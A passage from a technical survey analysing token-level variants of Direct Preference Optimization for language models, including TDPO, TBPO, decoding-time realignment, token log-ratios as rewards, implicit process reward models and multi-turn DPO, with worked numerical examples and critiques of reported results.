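The one-step definition is easier to use in practice because $V_{\text{ref}}$ is a plain average over continuations sampled from the reference model, whereas a few rare continuations can dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ used to compute the soft value. Zeng, Liu and colleagues also prove that if a policy's average $A_{\text{ref}}$ is at least zero at every prefix, its expected return is at least that of the reference model, though this does not establish that the policy is optimal.

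However, a trained model uses $\tilde\pi$ at every token, so the reference model does not generate the remaining tokens. In the proof example, such a model would complete nearly every proof it started, but it starts one only 27% of the time. Its average reward is 4.15, and its regularised return is 3.42, compared with 7.01 for $\pi^*$. It also departs from the reference model more than this average reward requires. The conditionally optimal policy for a $\beta$ of about 4 has the same average reward with a KL divergence of 0.40 instead of 0.73.

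*Q♯* (2025) makes this objection to methods that guide generation with $Q_{\text{ref}}$, calling the practice "not principled" for the regularised objective. *Transfer Q Star* (2024) instead estimates $Q^*$ using a model already trained on preferences.

### The TDPO loss

Training $\tilde\pi$ from comparisons requires writing a response's reward in terms of $\tilde\pi$. The telescoping argument also works with the reference model's ordinary values, so the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between the two responses' sums of $A_{\text{ref}}$.

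Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\tilde\pi$ gives

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

Two responses pass through different prefixes, so their $Z(s)$ terms do not cancel each other. But the advantage subtracts the reference model's average of $Q_{\text{ref}}$ at the same prefix, and this removes $\beta\log Z(s)$. What remains is

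$$A_{\text{ref}}(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

For token a in the proof example, the log-ratio is $-0.62$ and the KL term is $0.12$. Their sum is $-0.5 = 1 - 1.5$, where 1 is the expected reward after token a and 1.5 is the reference model's average.

The KL term runs in the opposite direction from the penalty in the regularised objective. It is large where the trained model gives little probability to tokens that the reference model often writes. Let $D_\theta(y)$ be the sum of these KL terms over the prefixes of response $y$, with $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\tilde\pi$. The resulting loss, TDPO₁, is

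$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(I_\theta(y_w)-I_\theta(y_l)+\beta D_\theta(y_w)-\beta D_\theta(y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

Without the last two terms, this is the DPO loss. Both losses use the same comparisons and the same Bradley-Terry model, but minimising them gives different policies. In the proof example, with unlimited comparisons and a perfect fit, a model trained with DPO would open with *a* 99.7% of the time, and one trained with TDPO₁ would do so 27% of the time.

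Zeng, Liu and colleagues then changed the loss because its gradient increases the KL term on preferred responses, which they feared would make training less stable. Their second version, TDPO₂, blocks that gradient and multiplies the KL difference by a factor $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5 in most experiments. Neither definition of optimality leads to 0.5, since a factor of 0 gives DPO and the derivation gives 1.

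"Token-level Direct Preference Optimization" tested a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, measuring alignment as accuracy relative to the preferred responses and diversity as the entropy of sampled responses. DPO scored 59.4% with an entropy of 3.20, TDPO₁ 60.1% with 4.73, and TDPO₂ 67.3% with 4.92. TDPO₁, which follows the derivation, thus made responses more diverse but hardly more accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy came with the changes in TDPO₂, which the derivation does not justify, so that gain is weak evidence for the one-step definition.

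### A Bradley-Terry model over tokens

TDPO still assumes that people compare whole responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the Bradley-Terry model to tokens instead. Their method, token-level Bregman preference optimisation (TBPO), pairs the token at position $t$ of the preferred response with the token at the same position of the other response. It assumes that people prefer the first of these tokens to the second with probability

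$$\sigma\big(S_t^w-S_t^l\big),$$

where $S_t^w$ and $S_t^l$ are the scores of the two tokens, each at its own prefix. In the variant TBPO-Q the score is $Q_{\text{ref}}$, and in TBPO-A it is $A_{\text{ref}}$. The policy they want to recover is TDPO's one-step policy, so their claim of optimality at every prefix rests on the assumption that the reference model writes the rest.

After the first difference between two responses, the paired tokens follow different prefixes, and their log-ratios are no longer directly comparable. Write $\ell_t$ for the token log-ratio of $\tilde\pi$. For TBPO-Q, the formula for $Q_{\text{ref}}$ gives

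$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t^w,a_t^w)-Q_{\text{ref}}(s_t^l,a_t^l)=\ell_t^w-\ell_t^l+\beta\log\frac{Z(s_t^w)}{Z(s_t^l)}.$$

The last term is the correction. If the preferred response already has the better prefix, part of the difference in $Q_{\text{ref}}$ comes from that prefix, and the correction prevents the loss from counting that part toward the next token. In TBPO-A, the difference between the two prefixes' KL terms replaces the correction.

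Computing $Z(s)$ exactly would require $Q_{\text{ref}}$ for every possible token, so TBPO-Q trains a small network on top of the language model to predict $\log Z(s)$. TBPO-A estimates each KL term from a sampled token, using the current model in place of $\tilde\pi$. Both then fit the predicted odds for each pair of tokens with a Bregman divergence, which measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The convex function determines the loss, and one choice gives DPO's logistic loss. Training averages this loss over positions up to the length of the shorter response and ignores the remaining tokens of the longer one.

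Nguyen and colleagues explain the similar results of the two variants by saying that both estimate the same correction. But the formulas above imply that

$$\log Z(s)=\frac{V_{\text{ref}}(s)}{\beta}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The corrections are therefore equal only when the two prefixes have the same value under the reference model. Otherwise, the variants rest on different assumptions about which tokens people prefer.

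### Can a label on a response apply to every token?

People give one judgement for each pair of responses, and TBPO treats the winner's token as the preferred one at every position. This can mislabel tokens, as in the two-token example from the previous section, where people prefer ab to ba two times in three. At the second position, TBPO compares b after a with a after b, and the copied label favours b two times in three. But b is the worse choice after a, with a reference advantage of $-0.55$, while a after b has an advantage of zero, so TBPO-A's own model predicts that b wins only 37% of the time. The response ab wins because of its opening token, but TBPO also counts b as preferred, even though b made the response worse.

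TBPO-Q avoids this error at the last position, where $Q_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of the finished response. At earlier positions, Nguyen and colleagues interpret the label as a noisy comparison of expected returns. This is reasonable if the reference model wrote both continuations, but averaging many such labels may not give the probability that TBPO-Q assumes.

Suppose the reference model completes 30% of proofs in the earlier example. Token a then has an expected reward of 3, against 2 for b, so TBPO-Q predicts that a wins 73% of comparisons. People who judge the finished responses almost always prefer a completed proof to the partial answer, but they prefer a failed proof to it only 12% of the time. Token a therefore wins only 38% of the labelled comparisons, even though it has the higher expected reward.

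The theory also needs a rule that connects tokens to responses. To get the probability that one response beats another, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each of its tokens beats the other response's token in the same position. If two responses have ten evenly matched pairs of tokens, each response beats the other with probability 1/1024, but these two probabilities should add up to one. The rule fits a judge who compares every position separately and names a winner only when one response wins at all of them, but the people who label preference data choose between whole responses.

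TBPO-Q gives the wrong odds even among the cases where such a judge picks a winner. For aa against ba, the odds should be 6 to 1, but TBPO-Q gives about 21 to 1 because it counts the benefit of the first a again at the second position. TBPO-A gives the correct 6 to 1. The proof that TBPO recovers $\tilde\pi$ uses the product rule and assumes a sufficiently flexible model and data that contain every possible comparison.

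Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, describing TBPO as a surrogate and saying that better local decisions are not always sufficient. They also argue that it does more than copy labels, because each comparison takes the prefixes into account. Accounting for the prefixes changes how large a difference between log-ratios the model should learn, but not which token counts as the winner. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) avoids labelling individual tokens as winners. It keeps the label on the whole response and gives the token log-ratios unequal weights in the sum.

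### What TBPO achieves

Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between model responses, and tested them on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness. The table gives the average scores.

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
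| TBPO without the correction | not reported | 68.37 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

Some of the largest gains over DPO were on grade-school mathematics problems, where TBPO-Q raised Mistral's score from 34.9 to 39.3 and Llama's from 74.2 to 78.9. In a test of multi-turn dialogue, two judge models gave TBPO-Q win rates of 73% and 77% against DPO, and 66% and 68% against TDPO. Training took about 40 to 55% longer than with DPO.

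These improvements are useful, but they do not establish that the token-level model is correct. Without the correction, the loss treats tokens at different prefixes as directly comparable, yet Llama keeps about half of its gain over DPO. The two variants assume different token preferences but score within a quarter of a point of each other. The Bregman loss alone does not explain the gain either, because a method that applies it to whole responses scored below DPO on both models.

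Nguyen and colleagues also swapped the labels of 10% of the training pairs. Llama's average fell to about 67.5 for both variants, still above the average for DPO trained on clean labels. The researchers did not report results for DPO or TDPO with the same noise, so the test cannot show which method tolerates it best.

### Changing the strength or the base model

The token log-ratios of $\pi^*$ depend on soft values, which in turn depend on $\beta$ and the reference model. In general, adjusting each token's log-ratio separately therefore does not convert the optimal policy for one choice of $\beta$ and reference model into the exact optimal policy for another.

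For whole responses the adjustment is exact. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show that if $\pi_\beta$ is the optimal policy for penalty weight $\beta$, the optimal policy for $\beta/\lambda$ is

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{C(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\lambda}.$$

The normaliser $C(x)$, like $Z(x)$, has too many terms to compute, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to each next-token distribution and renormalise at every prefix. They do this by adding $\lambda$ times the trained model's logits to $(1-\lambda)$ times the reference model's. They describe the result as an approximation.

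In the two-token example, setting $\lambda=2$ has the same effect as doubling the reward. The exponentials of the rewards become 36, 4, 1 and 1, so the exact probability of opening with a is $40/42\approx0.952$. The token-by-token method squares the first-token ratios, 1.6 and 0.4, and renormalises:

$$\frac{0.5\times1.6^2}{0.5\times1.6^2+0.5\times0.4^2}=\frac{1.28}{1.36}\approx0.941.$$

The gap comes from the normalisers at the second token. After a, the squared ratios are 2.25 and 0.25, and their average under the reference model is 1.25. After b, both ratios are 1, so the average is 1. The token-by-token method divides by these numbers at the second step, which removes them from the probabilities of complete responses. The exact policy includes them in the choice of the first token:

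$$\frac{1.28\times1.25}{1.28\times1.25+0.08\times1}=\frac{1.60}{1.68}\approx0.952.$$

A prefix has a larger normaliser when its continuations vary more in reward, because a stronger policy can gain more by choosing among them. The first-token ratios omit this extra gain because they were computed for the weaker policy. The two methods agree at the last token because no normaliser comes after it.

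Weakening the policy can make the error much larger. In the original proof example, when $\beta$ rises from 1 to 10, the exact probability of opening with *a* is 0.49, but the token-by-token method gives 0.64. The method still favours *a* because it uses the ratio from $\beta = 1$, which reflects a policy that almost always completes the proof.

Changing the base model causes the same problem. Suppose we apply the first-token ratios from the proof example to a model that also chooses *a* and *b* equally often but completes only one proof in 10,000. The adjusted model still starts with *a* 99.7% of the time, although the exact optimum for that base model is 30%. The ratios include the old model's soft values, so we would have to recompute the ratios to account for the new model's weaker continuations.

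Liu and colleagues tested how much the approximation matters when $\beta$ changes. They trained summarisation models separately at several values of $\beta$ and compared them with token-by-token adjustments of a single model. On 1,000 prompts scored by a judge model, the two methods generally had similar win rates, even when the adjustment was to a $\beta$ much smaller than the original. This suggests that the approximation is often good enough for choosing $\beta$. It is weaker evidence about individual tokens, because two models can have similar win rates but different next-token probabilities, and the separately trained models also only approximate the optimum.

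## Does a token's log-ratio measure what that token contributed?

A token's log-ratio measures how much the token changed the response's prospects, which can differ from the reward people would give the token itself. Under the optimal policy, the log-ratio equals the token's own reward plus the change in soft value the token causes. Comparisons of whole responses cannot separate these two parts, so they cannot show how people would divide a response's reward among its tokens.

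### What the log-ratio contains

Substituting the soft Bellman equation into the soft advantage gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

When the only reward comes at the end, the log-ratio of every token except the last is only a change in soft value. In the two-token example, the first token, a, therefore has a log-ratio of $\ln 1.6$ before the response receives any reward.

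The log-ratio compares a token with what the reference model would have written in its place. Since no probability exceeds one, the log-ratio is at most $\beta\log\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$. At $\beta=1$, if the reference model writes a token 99% of the time, as it often does with a closing bracket in a computer program, the token's log-ratio is at most about 0.01, even if the response would be worthless without it.

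The size of $\beta$ also affects which tokens have large log-ratios. Suppose a correct answer to a maths problem has reward 1 and a wrong one has reward 0. From the current prefix, the reference model has a 50% probability of reaching the correct answer. A mistake lowers this probability to 5%, and the response then ends with a wrong answer. When $\beta$ is very large, soft values are close to these probabilities, so the mistake has a log-ratio of about $-0.45$ and the log-ratios of the tokens after it total about $-0.05$. At $\beta=0.05$, the soft values before and after the mistake are 0.97 and 0.85, because the optimal policy would almost always recover. The mistake then has a log-ratio of $-0.12$, and those of the tokens after it total $-0.85$. Someone looking for the most negative log-ratio would find the place where the response failed to recover, and could miss the mistake.

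### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Let $\Phi$ be a *potential*, a function that assigns a number to every prefix. *Potential-based reward shaping* replaces the reward $r$ with

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with proving that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They add that, for language models, shaping also leaves people's predicted choices unchanged.

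Both results are easy to check if the potential of every finished response is zero. When $r'$ is summed over a response, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total reward falls by $\Phi(s_0)$. This amount is the same for every response to the prompt, so the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities, which depend only on reward differences, don't change. Shaping also lowers both $Q^*(s,a)$ and $V^*(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so their difference, the soft advantage, stays the same, and so does every token log-ratio.

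The table shows three ways to divide the reward of aa in the two-token example, followed by the log-ratios.

| Division of the reward | Opening a | Second a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | ln 6 | ln 6 |
| Split between the tokens | ln 4 | ln 1.5 | ln 6 |
| All at the opening | ln 6 | 0 | ln 6 |
| Token log-ratios | ln 1.6 | ln 1.5 | ln 2.4 |

In the first three rows, the reward for b after an opening a is $\ln 2$, $\ln 0.5$ and $-\ln 3$ respectively, but the total for ab is always $\ln 2$. All three ways of dividing the reward between tokens predict the same choices and lead to the same policy, whose log-ratios are in the last row. Even unlimited comparisons of whole responses could not show whether people like the opening a for its own sake or only for what it leads to.

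The log-ratios are themselves a shaped reward, with the soft value as the potential. They are the only version of the reward for which every prefix has a soft value of zero. A model rewarded with them could choose each token well from its immediate reward alone. This is a good reason to use them in training, but it doesn't make them the reward people have in mind. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) acknowledge that shaping makes the token reward ambiguous and adopt the log-ratio as a practical convention.

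A theorem in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) appears to give a stronger result. According to the theorem, DPO produces an optimal estimate of a token-level reward function, which is proportional to the token log-ratio. The theorem assumes that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. Any response reward satisfies this assumption, because one can always assign the whole reward to the last token.

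The proof repeats the token-level derivation of DPO, then defines each token's reward as its log-ratio alone. But a token's exact reward also includes $V^*(s)-V^*(s')$, which generally cancels only in the sum over a response. The proof therefore shows that the log-ratios are one valid way to divide a response's reward among its tokens, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. It does not show that people would divide the reward this way, although Yang and colleagues describe the result as marking each token's contribution.

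This affects SePO, a method built on the theorem. SePO ranks tokens by log-ratio and trains a model only on selected ones. If it kept one token of aa, it would keep the first a, because $\ln 1.6$ is larger than $\ln 1.5$. If people's reward came entirely at the end, a ranking by reward would keep the second a instead. Choosing the tokens that most improved the response's prospects may still be a sensible way to train, but the theorem does not show whether it is.

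### The running sum of log-ratios

When the only reward comes at the end, the consistency condition of Nachum and colleagues implies that the optimal policy's log-ratios from the prompt to an unfinished prefix $s_t$ sum to $V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_0)$. This sum measures how much better the prefix is than the prompt alone as a starting point. For a complete response, the reward replaces $V^*(s_t)$.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved a similar identity for any trained model $\pi_\theta$, whether or not it is optimal:

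$$\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid s_i)}=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[e^{I_\theta(y)/\beta}\big].$$

Here $y$ is a complete response that begins with $s_t$, and $I_\theta(y)$ is its implicit reward. The exponential inside the average is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Averaging it over the reference model's continuations replaces their reference probabilities with their probabilities under $\pi_\theta$, which sum to one, so only the ratio for the prefix remains.

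The running sum is thus the soft value of the prefix if we take the model's implicit reward as the true reward. The argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so the identity holds for DPO, for other losses and even for a badly trained model. The identity guarantees that the scores of prefixes are consistent with the scores of complete responses, so any errors in the scores of complete responses carry over to the prefixes.

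The running sum is an exponential average of the reward, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. For a fixed reward it therefore lies, like any soft value, between the ordinary average and the maximum. Yuan and colleagues argue that it is more accurate than either because the average underestimates a step's value and the maximum overestimates it, but a number between the two need not be close to the true value.

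### Process rewards from outcome labels

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, whereas an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished solution. Training a process reward model normally requires labels for the steps. One way to label them automatically is to sample several continuations after each step and check how many reach the correct answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 80 extra solutions for each question.

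Yuan and colleagues avoid this by training on complete solutions, labelled only as right or wrong. A step's reward is the running sum at its end minus the running sum at its start. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 33,000 maths questions with eight solutions each. They then used it to score solutions written by three separate models, and chose the solution whose lowest-scoring step had the highest score. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, this worked better than their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which uses step labels estimated by sampling. Collecting the data for Math-Shepherd took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome reward model.

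This test measures how well the scores pick out a good complete solution, so it is weak evidence about individual steps. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data did not improve the results. When the reward model came from a model with earlier preference training, leaving out the reference model also lowered accuracy little or not at all, even though the scores are then no longer log-ratios. A test like this could hardly detect whether the scores were good estimates of the soft advantage.

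Some of the models used a cross-entropy loss, which trains $\sigma(I_\theta(y))$ to predict whether a single solution is correct. This loss has no second response to cancel the constant for the prompt. By the identity above, $e^{I_\theta/\beta}$ averages exactly one over solutions sampled from the reference model. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the average implicit reward of its correct solutions cannot exceed $\beta\ln 2$. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used, this limit is 0.035, or a predicted 51% chance of being correct. The model can still rank solutions well, because wrong solutions can have much lower scores. However, its scores cannot be accurate probabilities across everything the reference model writes.

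*ProcessBench* tests step scores more directly, because the scorer has to locate the first wrong step in a solution. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, to score solutions. The table gives F1, which combines the rates of correct detections and correct acceptances, alongside accuracy in choosing among complete solutions.

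| Training method | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy of choosing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| Outcome labels, as in Yuan and colleagues | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| IPVRM | 39.1 | 28.1 |

Of the two older methods, the one that was better at choosing solutions was worse at finding mistakes. IPVRM, from Gao and colleagues, also uses log-ratios. At every prefix, it averages the log-ratios of the tokens so far and trains that average to predict whether the solution will end correctly. The older methods train only the total for the complete solution, which leaves largely open how that total is divided among the steps.

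The large gain suggests that this training target was a problem, but it does not show that IPVRM learned the soft advantage. IPVRM's target is the chance of success when the model that wrote the solutions continues, which is an ordinary value, not a soft one. The older models' low scores may also partly reflect the format of the solutions they judged, which differed from their training data.

Even an exact soft advantage might not do well on ProcessBench. A wrong step that the optimal policy could easily repair has only a slightly negative log-ratio, while a correct step towards a dead end can have a very negative one. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains on the position of the first wrong step, on the grounds that correctness can become ambiguous afterwards. The log-ratio remains well defined after a mistake, but it measures the change in soft value rather than whether a step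 is correct.

There is no natural log-ratio below which a step counts as wrong. For its comparison on ProcessBench, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tried several rules for turning changes in score into verdicts, and chose the rule and threshold separately for each model using the benchmark's grade-school problems.

### Do DPO models find the tokens that matter?

*Credit assignment* means working out which parts of a response earned its reward. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for it in a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. They altered correct summaries of three posts and coloured each token by its log-ratio. In one summary, they changed a job offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The altered words had low log-ratios, while the log-ratios of most other words changed little. The false job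 title had a low log-ratio even though it came after the false salary, as one would expect if the model scored each token given the text before it.

These examples show that training on whole summaries can produce log-ratios that respond to a local error. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and call for larger studies. Three examples cannot show how often the method works, and they leave another explanation open. Suppose training had only made the model more confident, by squaring the reference probabilities and renormalising them. Unlikely words would then have negative log-ratios whether or not they were false, and a salary of $250,000 is unlikely in a summary of this post. Adding unlikely but accurate words to the summaries would help distinguish the two explanations.

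Zhao and colleagues measured how the ranking of tokens by log-ratio changes during training. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with DPO on 2,000 comparisons and tracked the log-ratios in 200 samples at 15 points. Only 56% of the tokens with the largest log-ratios, positive or negative, were the same early and late in training. Their plots use the top fifth of tokens, and two unrelated rankings would have about 20% of those tokens in common.

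Earlier work had found large log-ratios on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues attribute these to the early stages of training, because the ranking of tokens by log-ratio gradually became more like the final one. But the correlation with the final ranking has to reach one at the final checkpoint, so its rise does not show that the ranking would have stayed the same with more training. Even a stable ranking could be wrong, and the experiment had no independent labels for the important tokens to check it against. A large log-ratio on a line break is not necessarily an error either, since a line break can determine whether a response continues as a list or a paragraph.

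The same experiment gives a reason for caution about individual tokens, because log-ratios varied most between later checkpoints at positions where the reference model was uncertain about the next token (rank correlation 0.86). These are often the positions where the model has a real choice between tokens, and where it would be most useful to know which token was better. Se-DPO updates token weights during training using both this uncertainty and the size of the log-ratio.

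### Autoregressive DPO

Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the Bradley-Terry model at every position instead of to whole responses. Write $\ell_i^w$ and $\ell_i^l$ for the log-ratios of the tokens at position $i$ in the preferred response and the other one. Their loss, ADPO, moves the sum outside the logistic function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\ell_i^w-\ell_i^l\big)\Big].$$

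In DPO, a large difference at one position can make up for a small or negative difference elsewhere. ADPO penalises a negative difference wherever it occurs. Like TBPO, it copies the response's label to every position, but it does not correct for the different prefixes. A version for longer units divides both responses into the same number of segments and compares the segments in order.

Oi and colleagues support the loss by proving that any reward for prefixes can take the form of log-ratios. The proof treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prefix before each token. Reward shaping balances such a term with an opposite change at the preceding token, but this definition does not require that. In the two-token example, suppose the whole reward comes at the second token, and we subtract $\ln 4$ from it whenever the first token is a. The exponentials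 of the total rewards of aa and ab fall from 6 and 2 to 1.5 and 0.5. The predicted share of people who prefer aa to ba falls from 86% to 60%, yet the two rewards count as equivalent. The result therefore does not show that ADPO preserves people's preferences between whole responses.

In practice, ADPO did somewhat better than DPO. With 256 segments, it raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 64.4% to 68.1%, and three other models' accuracy by 1.1 to 2.2 percentage points. Dividing responses into only two segments gave no consistent gain. Oi and colleagues suggest that such coarse divisions split the text at arbitrary places.

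Oi and colleagues also compared early, middle and late checkpoints of Llama 3 8B trained on maths to see where in a response the preferred and dispreferred log-ratios differed most. At first the difference was largest in the middle and later parts. It then moved towards the beginning, and by the end of training it was sharply concentrated in the final part. They interpret this as the model first correcting late reasoning steps, then the set-up of the solution, and finally the tokens that give the answer.

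The measurements establish this sequence for one model trained with ADPO. They provide little evidence about DPO, which does not require a difference at each position. They are also averages over relative positions in many responses, without labels for where each solution went wrong. Right and wrong solutions usually end with different answers, so a model that had learned only to recognise good final answers could produce the same late concentration. An exact soft advantage with a small $\beta$ could too, as in the example of the unrepaired mistake. One could separate these explanations by comparing the log-ratios of solutions that have the same wrong answer but make their first mistake at different, known steps.

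## What must hold of the task and of the people who compare responses?

The token-level derivation of DPO assumes that both responses answer the same prompt and run to the end, and that each token fully determines the next prefix. If any of these conditions fails, soft values that should cancel remain in the difference between the two rewards, and the DPO loss attributes them to the tokens. The derivation also assumes that people choose by total reward with logistic noise. If they judge in some other way, the loss may fit the wrong quantity.

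### Unfinished responses and single reasoning steps

Consider a fragment of a response that starts at prefix $s_i$ and stops at prefix $s_j$. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of the token at step $t$ under the optimal policy. The telescoping sum now keeps a soft value at each end:

$$\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_i)-V^*(s_j)+\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\ell_t.$$

If people compare two fragments by the reward earned within them, DPO attributes any difference between the values at the fragments' boundaries to the model's tokens. It would still reinforce the tokens of a fragment that people preferred only because it started from a better prefix.

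Training data for reasoning often compare single steps. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Chen and colleagues that searches over solutions to a maths problem, picks two next steps that follow the same text, and trains on the pair with ordinary DPO. Because the two steps share a starting point, $V^*(s_i)$ cancels. But the steps stop before the answer, so the result of training depends on what the labels compare.

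In the two-token example, suppose people compare only the opening tokens a and b, and all the reward comes at the end. If they judge by the reward so far, both tokens score zero, people split evenly, and DPO learns to open with a half the time. If they judge by the average reward of the reference model's continuations, 78% choose a, and DPO learns to open with a 78% of the time. The share choosing a matches the optimal probability, 80%, only if they judge by the soft value of the resulting prefix. DPO can therefore learn correctly from single steps, but the labels have to reflect the soft value of everything that could follow. According to Xiong and colleagues, the search in Chen's method estimates an unregularised value, so even perfect training on its labels would not give exactly $\pi^*$.

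Comparing fragments of equal length also cannot show how much people care about length. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a walker on a grid who loses one point per step until reaching a goal. If each step earned a point instead, the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. This change adds the same amount to the total reward of any two fragments of equal length, so comparing them by reward cannot reveal it. Comparing complete responses does, because they usually differ in length.

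### When someone else writes part of the text

When a model calls a tool or talks to a person, the reply becomes part of the prefix. If the reply is uncertain, the soft Q-function has to average over it:

$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

The optimal policy keeps its exponential form, and its log-ratio still equals $Q^*-V^*$. But step $t$ now subtracts an *expected* soft value, while step $t+1$ contributes the soft value of the prefix that actually came about. The two no longer cancel, and the total reward becomes

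$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\ell_t+\sum_t\Big(V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The last sum, which Xiong and colleagues derived turn by turn, measures how much better the replies turned out than expected. It generally differs between two conversations that start from the same prompt, so subtracting one reward from the other does not remove it.

Suppose a software agent can restart a faulty server at once or make a backup first. An immediate restart works 90% of the time, for a reward of 3, and otherwise destroys data, for a reward of −20. Making a backup first always earns 2. The reference model chooses each option half the time, $\beta=1$, and the agent has nothing left to decide after the server's reply. The expected reward of an immediate restart is 0.7, so its luck is 2.3 when it works and −20.7 when it fails.

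People who compare outcomes prefer a successful restart to the backup 73% of the time, and almost never prefer a failed one. Overall, they prefer the restart in 66% of comparisons. The restart's log-ratio is the same whatever the server replies, so DPO can fit only the overall 66%.

| Policy | Probability of restarting at once |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 21% |
| DPO, with the reply left out of the loss | 66% |
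| DPO, with the reply treated as the model's own text | 71% |

The logistic function flattens large differences, so the estimate is wrong even though luck averages to zero over replies. A catastrophe that scores 22 points below the backup counts as one lost comparison, and more data would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The case in the last row is worse, because DPO then shifts probability towards whole transcripts that end well, as if the agent could choose the server's reply.

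Xiong and colleagues leave the reply's tokens out of the loss and call the result multi-turn DPO. They state that the method is valid only when replies are deterministic. Their application satisfies this condition, since a code interpreter normally returns the same output for the same code. Training in repeated rounds on fresh solutions raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on grade-school maths problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH problems. These gains show that preference training can work with tools, but not that it works when replies are uncertain.

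When replies are uncertain, Xiong and colleagues show that, with probability at least 0.9, the magnitude of the luck term is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the soft values reached. Long conversations with unpredictable people therefore allow the largest errors. They propose training a separate network to estimate soft values, then using its estimates to correct the loss for luck. This would bring back much of the reinforcement learning that DPO was meant to avoid, and they left it for future work.

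### Can DPO teach an agent to explore?

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggested in 2024 that DPO on full trajectories "could learn optimal exploration behaviour", for instance in agents that browse the web before answering. Their derivation supports this if the environment is deterministic, as in a saved copy of the web where a query always returns the same pages. The derivation does not cover live pages that change or users who reply.

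A difficulty remains even in a deterministic environment. The optimal policy there already accounts for what each query will return, whereas a real agent explores because it cannot predict this. Suppose every server in the example has a name, and each one either always survives a restart or always loses data, so that every transition is certain. A model that cannot tell from the names which servers are safe still has to treat them all alike, and training on comparisons pooled over many servers again leads it to restart 66% of the time. DPO may still teach an agent to gather information when people reward this, but the derivation does not guarantee that the agent will weigh the possible findings correctly against the effort and risk of looking, as optimal exploration requires.

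Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, attribute the trouble to the normaliser, which depends on the current state and so does not cancel over several turns. In fact the intermediate normalisers do cancel when replies are deterministic, as in the telescoping derivation. Their method, DMPO, penalises departures from the reference model's distribution over state-action pairs, which has a single normaliser for all states. It also adjusts for the length of each trajectory. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a weight on the log-ratio of turn $t$ out of $T$, counting from zero:

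$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

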